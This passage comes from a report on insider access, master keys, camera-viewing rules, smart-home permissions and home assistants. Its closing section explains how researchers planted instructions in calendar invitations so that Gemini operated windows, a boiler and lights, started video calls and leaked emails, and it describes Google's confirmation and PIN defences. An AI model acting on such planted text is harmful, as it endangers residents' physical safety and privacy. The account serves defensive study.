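Ring and Verkada both settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and federal courts entered orders that bind them for 20 years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered Ring's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered Verkada's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* in 2024.

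| | Ring, June 2023 | Verkada, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing by staff | Only for listed purposes, or with the customer's express consent | Only as far as the job requires |
| Review of permissions | At least every 12 months | Regular and documented |
| Logging | Every time someone accesses a recording | Networks and equipment, to find abnormal activity |
| Outside assessment | After one year, then every two years | After 180 days, then every two years |
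| Payment | $5.8 million | $2.95 million, for unlawful marketing emails |

Under the order, Ring may let staff view a private recording without the customer's consent when the law requires it, to investigate suspected illegal activity, to protect its legal rights, or to prevent harm or financial loss. Otherwise it needs consent, and accepting the general terms of use doesn't count. Requiring consent means that someone outside the company must approve the viewing, but when consent isn't needed, the order doesn't require a second employee to approve it. Staff must take training and attest that they will look only for the stated purpose. The attestation is only a promise, like the agreement not to misuse data that Ring's employees had already signed.

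These limits apply to "human review" by employees and contractors, so they seem not to cover an AI agent that searched recordings on Ring's behalf. Ring's wider duty to protect the recordings would still apply.

The Verkada order relies more on monitoring than on consent. Verkada must establish what normal activity looks like and respond to departures from it, but the order does not require a customer's consent before staff watch. Monitoring should help against an intruder who suddenly opens thousands of cameras. It may do less about staff who have always watched too much, because their viewing would count as normal, as it did to the supervisor at Ring. The order also covers Verkada's door-access products, and the information the company must protect includes badge numbers and access levels.

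The outside assessments are the strongest separation of duties in either order. The FTC must approve the assessor, who may not rely primarily on management's assertions and must identify the evidence behind each finding. The assessments take place every two years, as do independent security reviews at American nuclear plants. Misuse of access could continue for a long time between assessments, so a company still needs to read its own logs, and the assessments can test whether it does.

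The FTC explained that Verkada paid its penalty over the marketing emails, and that the camera allegations led only to the security programme. Ring's money went to customers in 117,044 payments, which the FTC (2024) announced in April 2024. The payments totalled more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each.

### Who reads the log

A customer discovered Aviles, a colleague noticed the Ring employee, and a news outlet told Verkada about its intruder. None of these discoveries began with someone at the company reading a log. An audit log can't stop misuse if no one else reads it, and anyone who does read it learns of the viewing only after it has happened.

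Reading a small part of a log can still be worthwhile. Suppose that an independent reviewer checks a random fraction f of all viewings and recognises an improper one with probability d. If each check is independent, the chance of catching someone who makes n improper viewings at least once is

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

For Aviles, n was about 9,600. A reviewer who checked one viewing in 1,000, and recognised only one improper viewing in ten, would have had a 62 per cent chance of catching him. Checking one in 100 would have made detection almost certain. The chances would be lower if the reviewer repeated the same mistake, such as assuming that a technician's address was a normal part of a service visit. But the result suggests that ADT could have found him years earlier with modest effort.

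The reviewer's success depends heavily on d, which depends on having something to compare the log with. A reason typed by the viewer is poor evidence. A support request opened by the customer is much better, because the reviewer can check whether the viewing matches the customer, camera and date in the request. The reviewer does not need to see the video, and giving reviewers access would only increase the number of people who can watch.

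Support staff can fairly object to strict prevention because a customer with a broken camera wants help quickly and may not be available to approve each step. Companies create powerful support accounts partly for this reason. Some viewing also cannot wait for consent, such as when an employee has grounds to think someone is in danger, and the Ring order allows for that. A prompt check by someone else is the natural safeguard for such exceptions. Routine support usually doesn't need an exception, because the customer has usually asked for help and can consent in the same conversation.

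Detection is also far more likely to catch someone who watches repeatedly than someone who looks once. The same careless reviewer who had a 62 per cent chance of catching Aviles would have a one in 10,000 chance of catching someone who looked only once. One look at the hallway camera may be all somebody needs to find out whether flat 4B is empty, and a burglar could be in and out before anyone opens the log.

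## Apartment master keys: Miya's Law

Miya Marcano, a 19-year-old student, lived and worked at Arden Villas, an apartment complex in Orlando, Florida. The county sheriff believes that a maintenance worker killed her in her apartment on 24 September 2021, after letting himself in with a master key fob, an electronic key that opens many doors. The building's system recorded the entries, which investigators used to reconstruct the afternoon, but it could not keep him out. In 2022 Florida passed a law in her name that makes landlords screen their staff, account for keys and give longer notice of repairs, but still allows one worker to hold a key to every apartment.

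### What the fob record showed

Armando Caballero, 27, had worked at the complex since June. Sheriff John Mina said Caballero had shown romantic interest in Marcano and she had rebuffed him several times, according to ClickOrlando's *Timeline* (2021). FOX 35 Orlando's *Miya Marcano* includes the timeline that the sheriff's office released from the fob record. At 2:14 p.m., an on-call maintenance fob, which investigators knew Caballero had, opened the deadbolt of Marcano's apartment. An on-call maintenance fob opened it again at 4:34. Marcano let herself in with her own fob at 5:06, and Caballero's car left at 5:52.

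Investigators think Caballero was waiting for her inside (WLRN, *Family of Pembroke Pines Teen Miya Marcano Questions Investigation Into Her Disappearance*, 2021). Searchers found her body at another apartment complex after eight days. Caballero died while authorities were seeking his arrest, so no trial tested the sheriff's account.

A door record shows which fob opened the lock, but not who was holding it. Investigators could connect the 2:14 entry to Caballero only because they also knew who had the on-call fob. If several workers had shared the fob without signing it out, the door record would have been as ambiguous as the records for Verkada's shared accounts.

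The fob was valid, so the lock opened normally both times. To prevent harm, somebody would have had to notice the second entry within 32 minutes and check whether a repair was due. Nobody outside the building knew anything was wrong until that evening, when her parents reported that they could not reach her. By then she was already dead, Mina said in WHDH's *Family of slain Florida woman questions investigation*, so reading the record after that call could only help to identify her killer.

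### What the law requires

Florida's governor signed *Miya's Law*, chapter 2022-222 of the state's laws, on 27 June 2022. The law contains four measures that affect entry to apartments.

| Measure | What the landlord must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, section 83.515 | Have an outside agency check employees' criminal records | Whether to employ someone with a conviction |
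| Key log, section 509.211(5) | Record the issue and return of all keys for each flat | Who keeps the log, and whether anyone records entries |
| Key storage, section 509.211(5) | Adopt policies on issuing, returning and storing keys | What the policies say, including who may hold a master key |
| Notice, section 83.53 | Tell the tenant at least 24 hours before a repair | Who gives the notice |

The screening must cover criminal records and sex-offender registries in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The law allows landlords to reject someone convicted of a violent crime, stalking or another serious offence that showed disregard for other people's safety, but doesn't require them to. Landlords previously had to give 12 hours' notice for repairs, and repair visits must still take place between 7:30 a.m. and 8 p.m.

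The new notice period applies to all tenancies, according to the Florida Senate's summary. The screening and key rules apply only to licensed apartment buildings, and the Florida Senate's *Lodging and Food Service Establishments; Membership Campgrounds* (2025) excludes college dormitories and most places with four or fewer rental units. The state could enforce most of the law from January 2023, according to ClickOrlando's *Enforcement of Miya's Law for renter safety goes into effect in 2023*.

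### What one worker can still do alone

Under Miya's Law, a reporting agency searches for convictions, and a state inspector can ask for the key log and the screening records at the annual inspection. These outside checks provide some separation of duties, because the landlord is no longer the only one checking its own conduct. But neither the agency nor the inspector has a role in individual visits to apartments.

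Miya's Law allows one employee to decide that an apartment needs a repair, notify the tenant, take the key from the office, do the work and write the log entry, all for the same visit and without anyone else's approval. An AI agent running the office could likewise send the notice, issue the fob and keep the log. Miya's Law doesn't forbid this, though it would go against NIST's advice on audit records.

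Longer notice doesn't make the tenant an approver. The Florida Senate's *Landlord's access to dwelling unit* (2025) lets a landlord enter for repairs after reasonable notice, and tenants may not unreasonably withhold consent. Notice does help a tenant recognise an improper visit, because a worker who arrives unannounced for a routine repair has broken the rule. But the tenant has to find out about the visit, and Miya's Law doesn't require a landlord to tell tenants that someone has opened their door.

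The notice rule has a broad exception. A landlord may enter at any time "for the protection or preservation of the premises", and in an emergency. If a pipe bursts at three in the morning, waiting 24 hours would ruin the flats below. Such emergencies are also the best argument for giving an on-call worker a master key. But the statute doesn't specify who must judge that the premises need protecting, so the worker with the key can decide alone.

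A master key provides far more access than repairs normally use. Suppose a worker holds one for a week in a complex of 200 flats. The worker can enter any of the 200 flats during all 168 hours, which amounts to 33,600 flat-hours of access. Ten two-hour repairs would need only 20 flat-hours, roughly what codes tied to individual work orders would allow. A key log would show that the worker had the master key all week, but not which flats they entered.

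Screening reduces the number of dangerous people who receive a master key, but it can find only those who already have a record. Managers may also trust a clean check too much, as Bunn and Sagan warn, and hand out keys more freely.

### A definition that may leave out the master key

The state's regulations seem to narrow the key log further. The Division of Hotels and Restaurants' *Rule 61C-3.0003. Definitions* (2024) defines a key, for section 509.211(5), as something "provided to a tenant or guest" to lock or unlock the door. A master fob issued to a maintenance worker doesn't fit that description. On a plain reading, the law named after Caballero's victim doesn't require landlords to log the kind of key investigators think he used.

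A tenant's lawyer could reasonably object that the statute refers to "all keys for each dwelling unit", and that a regulation shouldn't remove what the statute requires. A careful landlord would log master keys anyway. But the inspectors belong to the division whose rule contains the narrower definition, so they probably have little ground to fault a landlord who leaves the master key out of the log.

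The same rule excludes independent contractors and agency staff from the definition of an employee, so the law would not require screening for an outside plumber sent to flat 4B. A House committee's version of the bill would have made landlords disclose in writing whether they screened employees or contractors, but the enacted law does not require this.

Existing staff may also be exempt from screening. In December 2022 the division proposed screening only people hired on or after 1 January 2023, according to Glover Law's *DBPR Proposes New Rule on Background Screenings for Apartment Employees*. Under that proposal, landlords would keep a form on site listing the employees covered and their hiring dates. The form would help an inspector check the screening, but it wouldn't cover keys.

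The amendment histories in the 2025 Florida Statutes show no changes to the key and notice provisions since 2022. There seem to be no published figures on how many landlords comply, or on whether the law has reduced unauthorised entry or violence by staff. Killings of this kind are too rare for one state's annual totals to show much about the law's effect. Unauthorised entries would be a better measure, but the law doesn't require landlords to record entries.

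Minnesota has a stricter screening law, the Kari Koskinen Manager Background Check Act of 1995. It covers workers whose duties give them the means to enter tenants' homes. It bars landlords from hiring people convicted of certain violent crimes, while Florida lets the landlord decide. Like Florida's law, it mainly governs hiring, and a worker who passes the check can still enter an apartment alone.

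### New York City limits what the door may record

New York City legislators were more worried about what landlords could learn from electronic locks. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 63* (2021), known as the Tenant Data Privacy Act, covers apartment buildings that use fobs, phone apps, fingerprints or other digital means of entry. It took effect on 29 July 2021, according to New York Labor and Employment Law's *The New York City Tenant Data Privacy Act* (2021), but owners had until January 2023 to adapt existing systems before facing liability.

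A landlord needs a tenant's express consent to enrol them in such a system, and may collect only what the system needs. The permitted data include names, flat numbers, card numbers, lease dates and, for security purposes only, the time and method of entry. The landlord must destroy or anonymise the record of a tenant's entries within 90 days. After a tenant leaves for good, the landlord has 90 days to remove the data that identified the tenant to the system.

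The law also prohibits landlords from using the data to harass or evict a tenant, or to deliberately track tenants' relationships. Without these limits, a landlord could use the front-door record to see how often a tenant's partner stays overnight and then look for a breach of the lease. Selling the data is also illegal, and tenants can sue over a sale for $200 to $1,000 each, or for their actual losses. The act creates no such right to sue when a landlord fails to delete records on time.

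### How far the two laws conflict

Miya's Law and the New York act hardly conflict in practice, even though one requires records and the other restricts them. No building is subject to both, and a landlord could probably comply with both in the same building.

Florida's log records who has been given a key. New York lets landlords collect the same basic information and keep a separate list of card numbers and apartments for activating and deactivating cards. The only apparent conflict is that New York's 90-day limit on keeping data would often expire before Florida's annual apartment inspection. But New York exempts data that a landlord needs to comply with another law, and a required key log would presumably qualify.

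The privacy rules also allow landlords to monitor staff. The 90-day limit covers the entries of "users", meaning tenants and people tenants have asked the landlord to admit. The act separately allows landlords to collect identifying data for their employees and others who act for them. A New York landlord could therefore delete records of tenants' movements every 90 days and keep the master fob's record for years. This would preserve the evidence most useful against an insider without building a history of tenants' private lives.

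It isn't always clear which group a person belongs to. An employee who lives in the building, as Marcano did, is also a tenant, and the act doesn't specify which rule applies when that employee opens a door with a staff fob. A plumber the landlord sends to 4B acts for the landlord, but may count as a user if the resident requests the plumber's entry through the building's app. The record of the same repair could then be kept for years or deleted after 90 days, depending on who made the request.

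New York's list of permitted uses comes closest to a real conflict. Landlords may use the data to grant access to the building and its common areas and to monitor those entrances, but for individual flats the list includes only granting access. A strict reading would prevent a landlord from checking a flat's door record for improper visits by staff. That reading is probably wrong, because the act also allows landlords to collect entry times for security and to keep data needed to detect crime. Still, a landlord who wants to audit staff has reason to ask a lawyer first.

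New York tenants can also refuse to use an electronic system for their own flat. If staff then enter with a metal key, the lock keeps no record, and a written log of who held the key may be the only evidence of the visit. Florida's requirement would be useful in such cases if it clearly covered staff keys.

Where the 90-day limit does apply, someone would have to review the record at least every 90 days to check all the entries before the landlord had to delete them. A reviewer who came once a year would find only about the last quarter of the year's entries. The act lets a landlord keep data needed to detect or prosecute crime, but nobody can tell on the ninetieth day which ordinary-looking entry will matter later.

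## Smart-home permissions: the SmartThings study and what followed

A smart-home platform connects a home's locks, lights, cameras and sensors and lets apps control them. The platform's designers decide how much an app can do once a householder approves it. On Samsung's SmartThings in 2015, approving an app often meant giving it access to everything a device could do, so an app that needed only a lock's battery level could also open the door. Later research found that people would divide permissions much more finely, although families who could do so at home rarely did. Matter, the current industry standard, separates permission to unlock a door from permission to issue codes for it, but its access lists cannot require a second person's approval.

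### How an app got access to a lock

A SmartThings home had a hub that communicated with the devices by radio. Users chose apps on a phone, but the apps ran on the company's servers. For each device, the servers also ran a program called a device handler, which passed on commands and reported the device's state.

SmartThings grouped permissions into capabilities, each a set of commands an app could send and facts it could read. The lock capability had two commands, lock and unlock, and one fact, whether the door was locked. The battery capability had no commands, only the battery level. Developers listed the capabilities their app needed. During installation, the platform searched the home for devices that had them, and the householder picked from the results. For a battery-monitoring app, the choices might include the front-door lock and a motion sensor in the hallway.

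The householder saw the names of the devices but not the capabilities the app had requested. Selecting a lock gave the app every capability in the lock's handler. The standard handler for one common type of lock had seven, including reading the battery level, locking and unlocking, and setting door codes. A battery-monitoring app used only one of them but received all seven.

### More than half the apps could do things they never did

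In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), Fernandes, Jung and Prakash measured how often SmartThings apps had more access than they needed. Because the platform's code was secret and the apps ran only on its servers, they downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 apps available in July 2015, along with all 132 device handlers. They wrote a program to list the commands and attributes each app used. The official documentation covered only 66 of the platform's 93 commands, so they recovered the full list from the platform itself.

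They looked for two kinds of over-privilege, which means holding permissions beyond those the task uses. Let R be all the commands and facts in the capabilities an app requested, and U those it used. The app is over-privileged if anything remains in

R − U.

In the study, 276 apps, or 55 per cent, had access to commands they did not use. One app that locked the door automatically needed only the lock command, but the lock capability included the unlock command too. Fernandes and colleagues point out that misusing the lock command can shut a resident out, while misusing the unlock command can let a burglar in. Similarly, switching an oven on at the wrong time can start a fire, while switching it off only spoils a meal. They suggest grouping commands by risk instead of by function.

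The second kind came from the way the platform connected apps to devices. The researchers compared the capabilities each app received with those it used, and found a surplus in 213 apps (43 per cent). The battery monitor is an example. The count is a minimum because the surplus depends on which devices a household owns, and the researchers assumed devices with the fewest capabilities. Some apps may have had both problems, so the two percentages cannot be added together.

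On SmartThings, excess permissions came mainly from the platform's design, and careful developers often could not avoid them. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues had earlier found excess permissions in a third of 940 Android phone apps, but there a main reason was confusion among developers. Some SmartThings developers had come to rely on the design, and 68 apps used capabilities they had never requested. One played music when a resident came home and also switched the speaker on, which took a second capability. If its developer had requested both, the householder would have had to pick the same speaker twice. This app's extra access was harmless, but it made the flaw harder to fix, because a stricter platform would have broken the app.

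To show that the excess privileges mattered, Fernandes and colleagues tested four attacks. They added a code to a door lock, obtained codes that a resident had set, turned off a holiday mode that makes an empty home look occupied, and set off a false alarm. Both lock attacks combined over-privilege with other flaws.

Over-privilege also undermines separation of duties. On SmartThings, a battery monitor and an app for managing door codes could both set codes, even though they appeared to have different jobs. A householder who installed them would have had two apps able to issue entry credentials while believing there was only one.

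The householder's approval was a weak safeguard. Fernandes and colleagues showed a battery-monitoring app to 22 SmartThings users, and 20 of them wanted it to monitor their door lock. The platform would have allowed the app to send their door codes to a remote server, but only three users thought it could, and all 22 said they would be upset if it did. The sample was small, but more than half of the participants had programmed professionally for over six years, so ordinary householders would probably have done no better. ADT's customers were in the same position when a technician asked them to approve an extra viewer.

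### What SmartThings changed

Fernandes and colleagues reported the flaws to SmartThings in December 2015. By April 2016, the company's security team said that staff were reviewing new and existing apps, including for the programming weakness behind one of the lock attacks. The team said it was also working to limit access to what each action needed, and planned to enforce this "using administrative means". This suggests that people would check the apps, which is weaker protection than a platform that withholds the unlock command from an app that only locks, because a reviewer may miss something and the app would still have the command.

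Two years later, He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, noted that SmartThings, unlike most devices they surveyed, let users deny outside apps access to certain capabilities. Samsung has since retired the system that ran the 499 apps. The percentages therefore describe one platform in 2015 and don't show how common over-privilege is in homes today.

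SmartThings' competitors also had problems at the time. Fernandes and colleagues found that Apple's HomeKit gave an app access to every device in the home or to none, and that Vera was similar. A third competitor, AllJoyn, allowed separate rules for each function of a device, but users had to write the rules themselves. Finer permissions are safer only if somebody sets them correctly, so it matters which distinctions people want to make.

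### What people would allow a child, a relative or a babysitter

He and colleagues put that question to 425 American adults recruited online. Each participant imagined owning a set of smart devices and considered one of 22 capabilities, such as switching a light on, watching live video or deleting a lock's activity log. The participant then decided whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an eight-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each have that capability always, never or sometimes.

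The main finding was that people decided what to allow by capability and relationship, not by device. On average across the six relationships, 33 per cent would never let the other person play music through a voice assistant, but 60 per cent would never let them order goods through it. With smart locks, about 26 per cent would never let the other person answer the door remotely, which included the option to unlock it, while 77 per cent would never let them delete the lock's log. The 26 per cent figure excludes the eight-year-old, who had no phone. A permission that covers a whole lock, like the one SmartThings apps received, cannot reflect these differences.

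| | Child aged eight | Visiting relative | Babysitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would always allow, averaged over capabilities | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Answering the door | Not asked | 78% sometimes | 67% sometimes |
| Default that He and colleagues suggest | Nothing without supervision | Only while in the house, and never locks, doors or cameras | Only lights and temperature, while in the house |

By comparison, 94 per cent would always trust a spouse, and fewer than 1 per cent would always trust a neighbour. For children, the answers depended heavily on the child's age. Most respondents (74 per cent) would sometimes let a teenager order things online, but 95 per cent would never let an eight-year-old do so.

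Participants treated relatives and babysitters similarly overall and trusted relatives slightly more, but they gave babysitters more access where the job called for it. For live video, 57 per cent would never give a relative access, compared with 33 per cent for a babysitter, who might need the cameras to look after a child. This pattern is close to the principle of least privilege.

The suggested defaults are stricter than some participants' answers. Most participants would let a babysitter answer the door sometimes, for instance to take a delivery while the parents were out. The timing of such cases can't be known when the defaults are set, so the owner would have to add the exception. He et al. propose that rules should name a capability, a type of user and a context, such as the time of day or who is at home.

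About 44 per cent of respondents said that who else was nearby might affect their decision, but they disagreed about how. Some would allow more while they were at home because they could supervise, while others would allow less because the other person could ask them. In both cases, a second person takes part in the act, as under a two-person rule.

Respondents held the firmest views about deleting the lock's log. Only 68 per cent would always let a spouse do it, and for each of the other five relationships, more than 75 per cent would never allow it. He et al. suggest that, by default, nobody should be able to delete logs, which fits NIST's advice on audit records.

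Each participant considered only one capability, so about 19 people answered for each, and a single person could move a result by five percentage points. The difference between playing music and ordering goods is too large for that to explain, but the smaller differences are less certain. The list of relationships also did not include a landlord, a plumber or a maintenance worker. Tenants might be stricter with them than with a babysitter they had chosen themselves.

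In the same survey, 64 per cent of people who would always let someone check whether the door was locked said that wrongly refusing this would be a major inconvenience. Some respondents feared that a system with this fault would lock people out. Their concern also applies to separation of duties, because adding an approver makes wrongful refusals more likely.

### Seven households that left most controls off

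People who say in a survey that they want detailed access controls may not bother to set them up at home. To test this, Zeng and Roesner built a phone app with finer controls and gave it to 19 people in seven households around Seattle for about a month (*Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, 2019). The app worked through SmartThings, which then gave all its users the same full privileges.

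The new app let a household reserve a device for certain people, or for people who were at home or near the device. The household could also let a restricted person use a device while an authorised person was nearby. A restricted person could also ask for permission, and the app would send the request to someone with more authority.

Most households experimented for a few days and then chose the least restrictive settings. Only one kept any restrictions on devices. Its three roommates each reserved their own bedroom lights, and none ever tried to switch another's on or off. Two families also used child accounts to stop some members from changing the settings. In one, a woman gave her husband a child account because he had caused confusion by connecting the same devices several times. He could still use the devices, so the account separated using the system from administering it.

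The most common reason for leaving the access controls off was trust. Participants also wanted to switch off forgotten lights remotely, and this happened more often than misuse of the lights. Some found the settings too complicated. A location rule at first had three options per device, but participants asked to set it separately for each person, which raised the number to 3n per device for n people. With five people and 14 devices, there are 210 options instead of 42. One mother wanted her nanny to control the devices only while in the house, but never took the trouble to add her to the app.

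Such controls may still be useful to landlords. All the adults in these homes had agreed to take part, so their relationships were probably better than average, and most of the devices the app controlled were lights and simple sensors. A tenant has much less reason to trust a maintenance worker with a master key, and a door lock is more sensitive than a lamp. Zeng and Roesner concluded that access controls suit a few clear cases, such as limiting domestic workers' access. The effort of setting up the controls would still be a problem, though, because a manager with hundreds of flats would have far more options to set.

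Notifications were more popular than restrictions. Fourteen of the 19 participants kept them on for every device, and several used them to monitor outside doors and windows. Others found them excessive, and one household received four each time somebody came through the front door. People who receive that many may stop reading them, as the guards at Y-12 stopped responding to alarms.

One household also found that its Amazon Echo voice assistant did not follow the app's restrictions. The mother used this to let her mother-in-law control devices without installing anything. SmartThings gave voice assistants unrestricted access, and the assistants did not check who was speaking. A restriction inside one app does not limit other ways of controlling the same device, whether through an older voice assistant or one built on a language model.

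### What Matter's access lists can express

The Matter standard moves the check from the app to the device. *CSA Matter 1.6 Release*, by Montenegro, Son and colleagues, describes Matter as a standard that lets products from different makers work together, and names Samsung, Amazon, Apple and Google among its backers. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, which publishes the standard, lists version 1.6, from June 2026, as the latest. Matter has covered locks since its first version in 2022 and cameras since November 2025.

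Each device keeps an access control list and refuses any request the list does not permit. According to the open-source software matter.js, each line of the list specifies the controllers (usually phones or hubs) it applies to, a privilege level and the parts of the device it covers. Each of the four main privilege levels includes all the levels below it.

| Level | What it allows | On a door lock |
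|---|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state | Seeing whether the door is locked |
| Operate | Using the device's main function | Locking and unlocking |
| Manage | Changing lasting settings | Changing how soon the door relocks itself |
| Administer | Changing the access list | Adding and deleting door codes, and deciding which controllers have access |

The Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide* explains that sending a command normally requires the Operate privilege, but that some functions, such as setting door codes, require a higher one. A battery monitor with the View privilege could therefore read a lock's battery level but not open the door, and a controller with Operate could open the door but not create a code for somebody else. On SmartThings in 2015, the battery monitor could have read the battery level, opened the door and created a code.

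The problem found in 55 per cent of apps remains, though. The Operate privilege covers both locking and unlocking, and an entry in the access list can limit an app to one function of the device but not to one command, so an app that only needs to lock the door every night can also unlock it.

The ladder of levels creates another difficulty. In symbols,

View ⊂ Operate ⊂ Manage ⊂ Administer,

so a controller that can issue codes for a lock can also unlock it. An owner cannot give one party the job of issuing codes and reserve remote unlocking for another. The owner can at least limit a controller's Administer level to the lock function, which should let it issue codes without rewriting the access list.

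The lists also lack most of the context that mattered to participants in the study by He and colleagues. They identify controllers, not people, so a babysitter and a parent who use the same hub have the same permissions. Entries have no field for the time of day or an expiry date. Some locks can attach a schedule to a door code, which would suit the plumber's visit to flat 4B, but the controller that issued the code keeps its own access until an administrator removes it.

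A line also has no field for a second person's approval. Each line permits a controller to act alone, and adding another administrator only adds another party that can do so. Version 1.6 introduced Joint Fabric, which lets several controllers "co-administer" the same devices. The Connectivity Standards Alliance describes the benefit as not having to set up each device separately for every company's system, and mentions no requirement that the controllers agree.

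The same release does separate proposing a change from deciding on it for thermostats. A service can suggest a temperature for a limited time, and the thermostat checks the suggestion against the user's preferences and recent changes. The thermostat can then reject it and return a reason. The alliance's summary of the release lists nothing similar for locks, where an unwanted command could do much more harm.

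Some locks let the owner require a PIN with every remote unlocking. This comes close to a second approval if only the resident knows the PIN, but a controller that stores the PIN can act alone. A company can also build an approval step into its own app, as Zeng and Roesner did. That step covers only requests that go through the app, because the lock would still accept commands from every other controller with the Operate level.

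## Home assistants: the Gemini calendar experiment and confirmation before unlocking

Google's Gemini assistant can read its user's calendar and email and operate devices in the home. In 2025 three security researchers showed that a stranger could exploit this combination by sending a calendar invitation. Google responded by making Gemini ask for the user's approval more often. Google's rules for device makers require a PIN for the riskiest actions, such as unlocking a door.

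### Fourteen scenarios, three of them in the home

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 prompt injection attacks against Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant. Using only their own accounts, they planted text in ordinary calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. In three of the attacks, Gemini operated devices in a flat, switching the lights, turning on the boiler and opening the windows. In others, it started a video call that showed the user to the attacker, or disclosed emails and meetings.

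The researchers rated each scenario with a method adapted from a car-security standard. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy). Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs. They rated the boiler and the lights as high risks and the windows as critical. Ten of the 14 scenarios were rated high or worse, which is 71 per cent, though the paper gives 73.

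The paper describes open windows, but Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows in a Tel Aviv apartment. A raised shutter doesn't let a burglar through closed glass, but the researchers gave the critical rating for privacy rather than burglary, because somebody could photograph the resident from outside.

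Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk with a full set of defences in place. The windows fell to medium, and the boiler and lights to low. The six likelihood scores then average

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17,

just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any score would make the attack "moderately likely" and return the windows to high. The scores reflect the researchers' judgement of what an attacker would need, not a new round of attacks, so the improvement is less certain than the categories suggest.

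### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to prepare defences. They presented the work that August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Google states in the paper that the defences reached all users before the presentation. Gemini now asks for explicit approval before risky operations, including some that control devices or cross from one application to another. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers that filter out planted instructions.

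Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes two further layers. One surrounds outside content with reminders to keep to the user's task, and the other notifies users when Google has stopped an attack. Google says it reran the original attacks with many variations and the defences held, but this was an internal test.

Andy Wen, a security manager at Google, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings on who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the 14 attacks had used emails or documents instead, but all three home-device scenarios in the paper began with calendar invitations. A user who kept the default settings may therefore have been safer than the demonstration suggests. Wen also said that no malicious hacker had exploited the flaws and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly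 rare".

Prompt injection attacks could become more common as assistants gain more powers, and filters probably won't catch them all. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, argues that no known method blocks prompt injection as a class. Google likewise says the problem can't be solved once and then left alone. Security therefore depends partly on what an assistant can do after planted text gets through.

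### Reading strangers' messages and controlling the house

As with the repair agent, least privilege alone would have allowed Gemini's combination of permissions, because a user who wants to hear the day's appointments and turn up the heating needs an assistant that can do both. But anyone who knows the user's email address can send them a message, and the assistant that reads it can also operate the boiler.

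Google had divided the work among specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for the home. Neither could start the other, and they did not share working material. However, both worked under a coordinating model that could call either of them, so they were hardly separate by Sandhu's standard.

Nassi and colleagues recommend that once an assistant has taken in outside material, it should not be able to start another agent or app without the user's confirmation. This resembles dynamic separation of duties, and the same rule would suit a repair agent that reads complaints and issues door codes.

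They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before an action, and a button to reverse it afterwards. They left the countdown out of their risk estimate because it relies on the user to stop the attack. Reversal works well for a boiler, which wastes little energy if someone soon switches it off, but locking a door again doesn't remove a person who has already come in.

### A PIN to unlock, but not to lock

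Google's *Secondary User Verification* lists the actions for which device makers must ask for a PIN if they want Google to certify their devices' connection to Google Assistant.

| Action | Check |
|---|---|
| Unlocking a door | PIN |
| Opening a door, garage, gate or window | PIN |
| Disarming an alarm | PIN |
| Switching a camera on or off | PIN |
| Locking a door or arming an alarm | None required; the maker may ask for a yes or no |
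| Switching on a light | None required |

Treating locking and unlocking differently follows the advice of Fernandes and colleagues to group commands by risk. Matter's access levels make no such distinction. The list also resembles the nuclear concurrence clause, because most of it concerns disabling a sensor or a barrier. It doesn't require a PIN to view a camera feed, and it doesn't mention issuing a door code, although a code can let someone in repeatedly.

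When a user asks Google Assistant to unlock a door, the request goes to the lock maker's service, which refuses it and requires a PIN. The assistant prompts the user for the PIN, by voice or on a screen, and sends the answer back for the service to check. The decision is therefore made outside the language model, as Christodorescu and colleagues want for such checks. An assistant misled by planted text still can't open the door unless it has stored the PIN.

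Asking for a PIN adds a second check, though not always by a second person. If a resident asks for the door to open and then gives the PIN, the same person has made and approved the request. If a stranger's message caused the request, the resident acts as an independent approver. A yes-or-no question also lets the resident approve the request, but it shows only that somebody answered, while a correct PIN shows that the person knew the code. Anyone within earshot can learn a spoken PIN, and a PIN shared by a household doesn't identify who opened the door.

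The PIN rule also depends on how makers and householders apply it. Google requires a PIN for opening a window, yet the researchers got Gemini to open windows. If the devices were shutters, as Wired reported, this may be because shutters are not on Google's list of devices that require a PIN. Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, a help page from a maker of smart-home hubs, tells users to switch on PIN protection and select the locks, alarms and garage doors it should cover. A householder who skips that step may have no PIN protection.

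Google's page mentions Google Assistant but not its successor, Gemini for Home, so it is unclear whether the same requirement applies to both. If a lock's maker checks the PIN, requests from Gemini should also need it when they arrive through the same connection. In its June release notes, Google (2026) still described the Gemini for Home voice assistant as being in early access. Like the assistant in the experiment, it can both manage calendars and control devices, and since May it has handled more complex, multi-step requests.

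The assistant has also gained access to cameras. Users can ask it when the nanny came home or who was at the door that morning. They can also set up automations that trigger other devices when a camera detects something, such as a delivery. These features give one assistant both camera access and control of other devices.

### Labels for tools that act on the physical world

A PIN protects one device at a time. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a framework that instead checks how information flows through the whole agent. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, which means software outside the model applies fixed rules to every action, whatever the model outputs.

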